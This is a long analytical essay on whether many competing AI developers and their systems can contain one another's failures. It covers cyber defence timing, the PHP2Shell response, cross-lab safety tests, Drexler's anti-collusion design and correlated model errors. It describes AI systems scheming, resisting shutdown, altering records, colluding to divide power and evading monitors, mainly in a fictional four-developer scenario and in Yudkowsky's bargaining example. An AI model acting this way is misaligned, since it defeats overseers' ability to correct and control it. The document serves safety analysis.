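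Defenders' speed matters as well as their effort. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get through several layers of defence before anyone detects them. If detecting an attacker takes as long on average as breaking through a layer, an attacker passes each layer half the time, and about one attack in 1,000 gets through ten layers. If detection takes twice as long, an attacker passes each layer two-thirds of the time, and about one attack in 58 gets through. Slower detection can therefore cancel the benefit of several layers. Defenders can respond by slowing down activity on their systems, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast data can leave a network.

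### How much time do defenders get?

Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. Since 2023, Buterin has promoted a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to build technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air, without putting one authority in charge of them. If d/acc worked, it would fix the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes without the surveillance he discusses.

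AI that helps defenders can often help attackers too, because a model that finds flaws in a program for its owner can also find them for someone trying to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up offence. Much therefore depends on whether defenders or attackers get the model first.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads. She points out that building the best model costs more each year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a dangerous ability away from everyone forever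 would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls that work less and less well.

The buffer is the gap between when frontier models gain an ability and when anyone can get it. Toner would lengthen it with limited delays to wide release and with better forecasts, so that defenders can start earlier. Much of the defensive work, such as training power grid operators and planning how to recover from large attacks, wouldn't need AI. She is not optimistic about a world where AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years, and she doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that act on their own.

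More developers make the buffer harder to protect, because it ends when the first one releases the ability without effective restrictions, however careful the others are. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so they recommend more effort to reduce the harm from widespread AI.

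More developers can also give defenders more help, so the calculation must include both effects. Suppose a leading developer restricts a new hacking ability, and each of its rivals will release the same ability without restrictions at a random time in the next year. With n developers in total, the first such release comes after 12/n months on average. Finding the important flaws and writing fixes would take six months with one developer's model, or 6/n months with n models working in parallel. Installing the fixes would take two more months, however many models there are.

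| Developers | Average buffer | Time defenders need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 | 2 months | 3 months |

With more than three developers, the defenders run out of time, because extra models speed up the search but not the installation. If installation took a week, defenders would still have enough time with 20 developers. Even this calculation is too favorable to having many developers, since a rival's model can't help defenders until the rival has caught up.

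### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, to give them time to secure their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as differential access, which means letting defenders use a capability before others can.

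The model's contribution is less clear than the announcement suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working method for taking advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

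The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

The evidence on how much frontier models help defenders find flaws is mixed. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so more spending could explain much of the increase. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used and heavily audited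 tool for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

This combination is fairly good news for defenders. If older models could already find many flaws, defenders had mostly lacked money and attention, which a programme like Glasswing can supply. An attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it, so restricting the model withheld from attackers the skill that had improved most, which was exploiting flaws. Defenders also benefited from that skill, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

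The buffer was short. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards. But Kimi K3, the open-weight model that British and American testers examined in July, was still much weaker at simulated attacks than the best closed models, which suggests defenders had at least three months before anyone could run a comparable model without restrictions.

### The PHP emergency

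In October 2026, people around the world had to fix two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, when one of them noticed the first signs, but nobody found a working attack. The security team couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled repeatedly.

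On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack while auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and two weeks later another security firm, Wiz, reported more ways to exploit it. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits these later reports with revealing how serious the fault was. This slightly supports the diversity argument, since PHP's defenders gained from having tools from more than one developer.

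Two teams found the same fault on the same day, which also suggests that PHP was on the favourable side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders can expect to find most of what attackers would. The coincidence is less striking because OpenAI ran the programme that had started Calif's audit less than two weeks before. A hostile team could have found the fault too.

The defenders then had 71 days before the public release of the fixes on 21 October. They needed that time partly because each organization that packages PHP had to prepare its own update. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the PHP project distributes source code, which these organizations turn into the versions that people install. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also wrote rules to protect websites whose owners would not update immediately.

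The flaws did not stay entirely secret until the agreed release time. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) records that Amazon later traced an attempted attack to 17 October. On 20 October, the two flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Then Chainguard, a company that had received the fixes early, published them more than six hours before the agreed time. This was dangerous for everyone else, because people with AI can now quickly work backwards from a fix to an attack.

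Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports don't hold up and the decision was wrong. Amazon's finding shows that at least one attacker was already active, but not that Chainguard had good evidence of it. Either way, the episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, because fixing PHP required telling many organizations in advance, and any one of them could end the secrecy for the rest.

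Attackers moved quickly once the fixes were public. GreyNoise, which monitors internet attacks through its own sensors, had counted 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws by 28 October (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). It confirmed only two successes against the sensors it had left vulnerable, both by the same attacker a week after the release. Those sensors are a small sample of the internet, and real organizations were also harmed. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after hitting targets in four countries.

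There was no initial wave of mass break-ins. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives much of the credit to the coordinated release, but also thinks the world was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The absence of mass break-ins can't by itself answer that question, because either a good defence or an exaggerated threat would explain it.

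Repairs also continued long after the October alarm. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). One fix was needed because the original repair for PHP2Shell was incomplete.

The emergency is good evidence that defenders with strong AI can contain a dangerous software flaw, but weaker evidence for giving everyone that AI at once. The defenders found the flaw early and mostly kept it secret for ten weeks. If attackers had had unrestricted access to equally strong models in August, more of them might have found it during those weeks, when few websites were protected.

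### Why biology is harder to defend

Most of the work of biological defence happens outside a computer. A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, but before a vaccine or drug can protect people, researchers have to show that it's safe and effective, factories have to make it, and health services have to deliver it. Moderna designed its covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. A perfect AI designer would have shortened those eleven months by at most two days. AI could perhaps speed up trials and manufacturing too, but it couldn't remove the need for them.

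Software defenders can also attack copies of their own systems to see what breaks, but nobody can do the equivalent with a population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a single study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One reason is that even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* observes.

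Biological attackers also have to work in the physical world, which gives defenders other ways to stop them. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA, so customers don't need their own machines.

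None of these measures requires defenders to match the attacker's AI. Screening has a weakest-link problem too, since an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check. It is also harder to enforce than limits on nuclear material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that countries could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

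A tenth company with a near-frontier model would therefore add little to biological defence. It might help discover a treatment, but nine other companies could already offer similar help, and the longest delays come after discovery. If its safeguards were weak, it would immediately give attackers a new source of help.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

A company that finds criminals using its closed model can add a filter, ban customers or withdraw the model. These measures don't work once people have downloaded the weights, because they can remove the safeguards and keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when strong models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce limits on answers or verify what people use the model for.

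Suppose a model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe in each month that attackers can use it. If its developer withdraws it after a month, the total risk is 1%. If people can download it and defences take three years to catch up, the risk is about 30%.

Toner's point about falling costs makes any one developer less responsible for the second figure. If somebody else would have released an equally capable open model six months later, the first release adds only about six months of exposure, or roughly 6%. But every later developer can make the same argument, which is Krueger's complaint about marginal risk. Losing six months can also deprive defenders of most of the time they have.

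Open weights have advantages for defence. A hospital can run an open model on confidential records without sending them to another company, and no developer can cut off its access. Researchers can study and retrain the model directly. Glasswing began with selected organizations, and even PHP, which most of the web depends on, needed outside programmes to get help from the strongest models. Smaller projects may never be invited, which is one reason Naam favours broad access.

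Weaker models can also help defenders. Epoch AI reports that the start-up AISLE claimed some small open models could recognize several of the software flaws Anthropic had showcased with Mythos Preview. Many defenders can search different programs at the same time, so they don't all need the best model.

When an open release introduces a new ability, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, so defenders have no head start. Open release is safest once the ability is no longer new and defenders have used stronger closed models to fix the worst flaws. Open models currently trail closed ones by several months, which makes this possible if defenders use the time and no developer releases the weights of a frontier model.

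### Which harms does broad access help contain?

Broad access probably makes attacks on well-maintained software more likely to be contained, at least after defenders have had a head start. Browsers and cloud services are the clearest cases, because their makers can install fixes for everyone. The attacks that still get through usually cause survivable losses, so defenders don't need to stop every one.

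AI helps defenders much less with software that nobody maintains. A water company with a decades-old control system may be unable to switch it off for repairs, so a list of its flaws would help an attacker more than the company. Some attacks on infrastructure could also kill many people before anyone repaired the damage. Backup equipment and manual controls may protect such a system better than another AI model.

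Broad access to models that give dangerous help with biological attacks capable of causing a pandemic probably lowers safety. The number of attempts, k, increases as soon as people can use the models, but the chance of stopping each one, c, depends mainly on DNA suppliers, laboratories and health services, which change much more slowly.

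## Can rival developers and their AI systems check one another?

Software updates and DNA screening help against people who misuse AI, but they do much less when a developer loses control of its own system. Someone then has to notice the problem, which may start inside the company, and get the system shut down before it spreads. Supporters of the diversity argument expect rival companies to test a developer's models and publicize their faults, and rival AI systems to inspect one another's work and oppose a system that goes wrong. Companies have already tested each other's models, but nobody knows how AI systems far more capable than people would treat one another.

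### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's released models. They published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared them with its own models:

- When a user tried to override the developer's instructions, the Claude models held out best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3.
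- They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- On factual questions designed to tempt models into making things up, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.
- In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering than when it couldn't.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, the tests covered flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. The other three were more willing to help with misuse, for example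 by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

These results don't support a ranking of the two companies. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests and chose deliberately difficult situations, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's models, which probably made Claude look better by comparison. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

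For containment, it matters more whether a rival finds something the developer had missed or would have ignored. OpenAI wrote that it had already seen similar results internally, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. So the exercise seems to have mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. But Anthropic covered some subjects outside OpenAI's usual focus, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which modestly supports the idea that different teams look for different problems.

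The tests also came too late to prevent much. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, but Anthropic hadn't tested it because it was unreleased during the tests. A serious loss of control is most likely to begin with a new model that a company is still using internally, and neither company let the other examine such a model.

Access also depended on goodwill. The news report *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes how the companies gave each other special access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards. Shortly after the research, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team, saying that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* later reported that the two companies had nearly reached another agreement.

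Companies can help outsiders check a released model without any such agreement. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Anthropic has used it to follow up earlier work in which leading models took harmful actions in simulated cases of blackmail, espionage and murder. The company published the follow-up to help other developers and evaluators look for similar failures.

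### Why a competitor might stay quiet

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a rival's model has good reasons to publicize it. The rival's customers may switch to the company, and an accident could harm it along with everybody else. But the rival could expose the faults in the company's own models in return, and a scandal may frighten customers away from AI in general or bring stricter rules for every developer. People may also discount an accusation from a company that profits from it.

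The number of rivals changes this calculation. Suppose that exposing a fault drives away customers worth 100 to the faulty developer, that its rivals share them equally, and that the scandal costs each rival 20. With two developers, the only rival gains 80 overall by publishing. With five, each rival gains 5 overall, and with ten, each loses about 9. Adding developers therefore adds companies that could report a fault but gives each less reason to do so. This assumes that companies care only about profit, but a company whose managers believe the fault could kill people might well publish at a loss.

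Competition also gives worried employees somewhere else to work, so they risk less by objecting or resigning. But resignations can leave a careless company with fewer people who would object next time. Customers are a weaker check on loss of control, since they rarely see what happens inside a laboratory and may even prefer some faults, such as flattery.

In September 2026, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its two main competitors. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), adds that the talks had lasted several weeks. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the talks needed no exemption from competition law and compared them to safety cooperation in aviation. His comparison leaves out the government investigators who examine plane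 crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

The three companies had also discussed a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Closer cooperation could give each company better access to the others' systems, but it could also weaken their motive to criticize one another, especially if they come to depend on a shared reputation.

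An independent evaluator such as METR could do much of this scrutiny even if there were only one developer. Rivals can add practical proof that a safer method works, other jobs for a developer's staff, and AI systems strong enough to help examine one another.

### Drexler's case against collusion

People may not be able to check systems more capable than themselves without using other AI systems, and those systems might side with the ones they are supposed to check. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks designers can prevent this even if no individual system is trustworthy. He set out the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and reprinted it with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

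Drexler would divide a large task among many systems instead of giving it to one all-purpose AI. Some would compete to propose plans, and others would critique them. People would use these critiques to help choose a plan. Specialized systems would then carry out small steps, while others monitored budgets, progress and compliance with the law.

Whether such systems could conspire depends on how people arrange them. Drexler lists six conditions:

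| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any two can communicate freely | Messages pass only through limited channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little of what others do |
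| They all know these facts about their situation | They lack that knowledge |

He thinks designers would often choose the right-hand column anyway. Competing proposals give better answers, and a fixed model that approaches each problem afresh gives more stable results. Each system also needs only the information relevant to its job.

Suppose a dangerous plan has to get past m critics, and each independently has probability q of reporting it. The chance that none does is

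(1 − q)ᵐ.

If ten critics each have a 30% chance of reporting the plan and decide independently, they will all stay silent about 3% of the time. If they are so alike that they always make the same choice, they will all stay silent 70% of the time, however many there are. Someone also has to judge the reports, because a dishonest critic can raise a false alarm about a good plan.

Drexler's conditions describe deliberately organized systems, and competition between companies doesn't automatically create those conditions. The current market is closer to the left-hand column, because it has only a handful of leading developers, and their systems can read about one another and may deal with each other repeatedly over the internet. One careful company could create most of the conditions in the right-hand column by itself, though separate developers would help by supplying models with different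 histories.

Keeping systems apart is also difficult in practice. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate during the Hugging Face incident. Drexler thinks long-term safety requires strong defences as well as his arrangement, since careless or malicious people could still build something dangerous.

### Could the systems bargain without us?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for decades, expects attempts to play advanced AI systems off against each other to fail. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines twenty superintelligent systems with different goals, and thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

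In his example, one system designs a tiny machine and another checks the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves a harmful design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a strong reason to approve the design. People can't verify such commitments or make equally reliable ones, so they can't join the bargain.

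AI systems with opposed goals could still collude, because two such systems would each rather have half the universe than nothing. But people might be able to make a better offer. If twenty systems have a 50% chance of taking over and would share everything equally, each can expect 2.5% of the total. People could promise 3% to the first system that exposes the plot, and they would have to reward only that one. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a system would believe the promise, since people would have an obvious reason to break it once the danger had passed.

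*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion without assuming that AI systems can read each other's code. It compares humanity to a tribe trying to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers may hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but their representatives meet far more often and understand each other better. By the time the tribe makes its next offer, the powers have agreed how to divide the land. Advanced AI systems could likewise exchange many offers before a person has read the first one.

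Rivalry between stronger powers can help a weaker one survive. Siam gave up territory to the British and French empires but stayed independent, partly because each empire preferred a buffer to a shared border. People might survive among competing AI systems for a similar reason if they controlled something that several systems needed, such as chip factories or power stations. That protection would disappear once the systems could run those things themselves.

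*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, questions how neatly AI systems could make agreements. Their goals may not fit into precise formulas that they could combine, and one system might deceive another about the code it is running. If so, rival systems would face some of the same trust problems as people. They could still have an advantage over people, but it would be smaller.

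People have made and kept promises to AI on a small scale. In *Making deals with AIs*, researchers offered models a share of a bounty and carried out their requests. Gemini-2.5-pro asked for its share to go to alignment research, and in three of five trials it named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The researchers paid in cryptocurrency so that anyone could verify the donation. However, the models asked for things the researchers were happy to provide, and they had no alternative deal worth vastly more.

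A balance among AI systems could also last without protecting people. Millidge (2026) expects systems to form coalitions against any rival that threatens to dominate them, much as states do. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, he describes a possible world in which many AI systems compete and cooperate, perhaps with a rapidly growing number of copies. He warns that this competition could gradually erode human values. The systems would have good reasons to stop any one of them from dominating the rest, but not necessarily to help humans.

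### A scenario with four competing developers

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) combines checking and bargaining in one fictional scenario. It differs from the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in two main ways: the leading American company has close competitors, and its most capable model resists being shut down. The story can help readers find gaps in an argument, but it isn't evidence that real systems would behave this way.

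| Developer | Position in early 2027 | Main system | What the system wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain (US) | About a month ahead | Agent-4 | Long-term goals that conflict with its developer's |
| Elaris Labs (US) | About a month behind | Elara-3 | Mostly what its developer intends |
| NeuroMorph (US) | About a month behind | Neuro-3 | Unclear, even after extra safety training |
| DeepCent (China) | More than six months behind, until it steals an OpenBrain model | Deep-1, later Deep-2 | Goals that conflict with its developer's |

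The main events are as follows.

1. Between January and August 2027, the companies rush to release products. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph then spends more on safety, and Elaris uses its research to train Elara-3.
2. In September, OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect Agent-4. Expecting a shutdown, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1 secretly agrees to cooperate, and the two become so dependent on each other that neither can seize power alone.
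3. In October, somebody leaks the researchers' concerns. The US president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts can't settle the matter. The president shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.
4. In November, a copy that escaped from China posts Agent-4's weights online. More than a dozen governments start using it. The president transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph.
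5. In December, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 also keeps Earth.
6. In 2028, the three systems build another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and their secret division of space. Humanity survives but permanently loses three-quarters of the universe it might have settled.

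Competition helps because NeuroMorph's research makes Elara-3 safer, and Elara-3 gives the president a usable alternative when Agent-4 has to be shut down. But another rival, DeepCent, gives Agent-4 an ally and somewhere else to run. The two American systems test each other only after the theft, so even a clear result would not have contained the failure.

The fairly hopeful ending depends on Elara-3 being honest and mostly aligned. Without Elara-3, the remaining systems would bargain among themselves, much as Yudkowsky expects. The scenario's main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He also thinks that having more developers makes it more likely both that at least one system will be aligned and that at least one will not.

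Several further assumptions matter:

- Elara-3 overtakes its rivals because the government gives it their computing power. The aligned system gains the upper hand when the United States ends competition among its own developers.
- Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth, so giving them distant space satisfies them.
- Elara-3 tells the White House about the negotiations. The other two systems hide the secret part of the deal from the governments that rely on them.
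- People have already prepared ways to verify that data centres aren't training new AI. For the first few months, countries also have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.
- The treaty holds. The author considers a breakdown plausible too, and says he chose this version largely because it was easier to model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic. He suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed.

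### What a useful check requires

To contain another developer's failure, a rival needs four things:

- **Near-equal ability.** A much weaker company or AI system may miss what a stronger system hides.
- **Access to see the failure.** The rival must be able to examine the model and records where the problem appears.
- **A motive to report it.** For a company, this could be profit, fear of an accident or a legal duty. For an AI system, it means preferring honesty to any deal that the failing system can offer.
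- **Power to act in time.** The rival must be able to stop the system or quickly persuade someone who can.

A rival with an 80% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the earlier ones, has only a 41% chance of meeting all four. Having several rivals helps, but less than it first appears to. If a failing developer has four rivals whose chances of meeting the first three conditions are independent, at least one will detect and report the failure about 94% of the time. But if they all rely on the same government, and it acts in time only 80% of the time, the containment probability is about 75%, and adding more rivals could never raise it above 80%. The 75% is just below the 80% that five developers needed in the earlier example to match one uncontained developer.

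The leading companies are probably close enough in capability to meet the ability condition now. Their access to one another's systems is much more limited. They can test rivals' released models, but they normally can't see unreleased models or what a rival's agents do during training and internal tests. Outside evaluators embedded in a company could provide some of that access, and they don't have to come from another developer.

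How much a company wants to expose a rival's failure depends on the kind of failure. It may eagerly publicize weak jailbreak protection, because customers can understand the problem and buy something else. It has less reason to investigate a problem that its own training methods might also produce. The motives of future AI systems are even harder to judge, since a system that reliably reports faults today might behave differently once another system could offer it something valuable.

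Of the things a developer needs to check a rival, the power to act is probably the scarcest. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a competitor's internal model can warn people, but it can't switch the model off. Only the model's developer, whoever runs the computers, or a government with legal authority and enough confidence in the warning to use it can do that. If the system can copy itself elsewhere within days, a report that takes weeks to agree and publish will come too late to contain it.

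## Are competing AI systems different enough to fail separately?

A rival can't stop another developer's failing system if its own system has failed too or it misses the same warning signs. The diversity argument therefore assumes that separately built systems mostly fail separately. Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption, and two of them tested it.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

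In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the output most of them give counts as correct. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. Airbus used a two-program variant to control the slats and flaps on the A310. Two programs that disagree have no majority, so the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

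For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

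Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Given how often each program failed, there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were in the geometry. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Two systems can therefore fail at very different rates and still not fail separately.

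Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so that different people get them wrong in the same way. Their experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may still be better than one, but by less than the independence formula predicts.

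Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, and 48 of their programs passed the entry tests. In a million cases there were 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut failures by two-thirds, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average trio would have failed less than once.

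Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar on 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain, so using different models does help.

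### How alike are the models?

Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 with four options | 71 | 60% | 33% |
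| 12,032 harder ones, mostly with ten options | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI ranks highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have gotten none. Part of that gap is presumably due to poor candidates whom every firm should reject, rather than to shared error. Still, twenty AI inspectors from this pool would give much less protection than twenty independent ones.

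The link with ability is the most worrying part, because the systems that would have to contain one another are the most capable ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined it in 130 models. They measured likeness as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A κ of 0 means that two models are no more alike than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by ability and compared each one only with other developers' models in its group. The more able the models were, the more alike their mistakes.

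They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. An AI system that inspects a rival's work could have the same bias without any collusion.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the Kim study, raises a serious objection to all these measurements. Models can fail together more often than simple independence predicts just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that models get 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones, and that half the questions are hard. Each model then fails on 30% of questions, so if failures were independent, two models would fail together on 9%. They will instead fail together on 13%, even if they have nothing in common except that both do worse on the hard questions.

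When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the measured similarity between models fell sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the adjustment hides the similarity. In a set of 72 models that included the GPT and Claude families, they couldn't tell whether the models shared blind spots or the questions were just hard. In a larger set of 451 models, most of them open-weight, some similarity remained and seemed to depend on who had built the models. This isn't settled, because Goel and colleagues had found that difficulty made only a slight difference.

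The dispute over why AI systems fail together matters less for containment than for choosing a remedy. If a disguised attack is too hard for any company's AI to recognize, five companies will miss it even if they trained their systems on different data. Training systems differently could remove a shared blind spot, but it wouldn't make a hard attack easy to recognize.

Several 2026 studies express likeness as the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. If the errors of N models have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

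N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that when models' errors have a positive correlation ρ, any number of models together are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models making rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty of these models were worth 1.65 independent ones, and a million would be worth 1.7. Five models that sorted software packages in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) were worth about 1.6.

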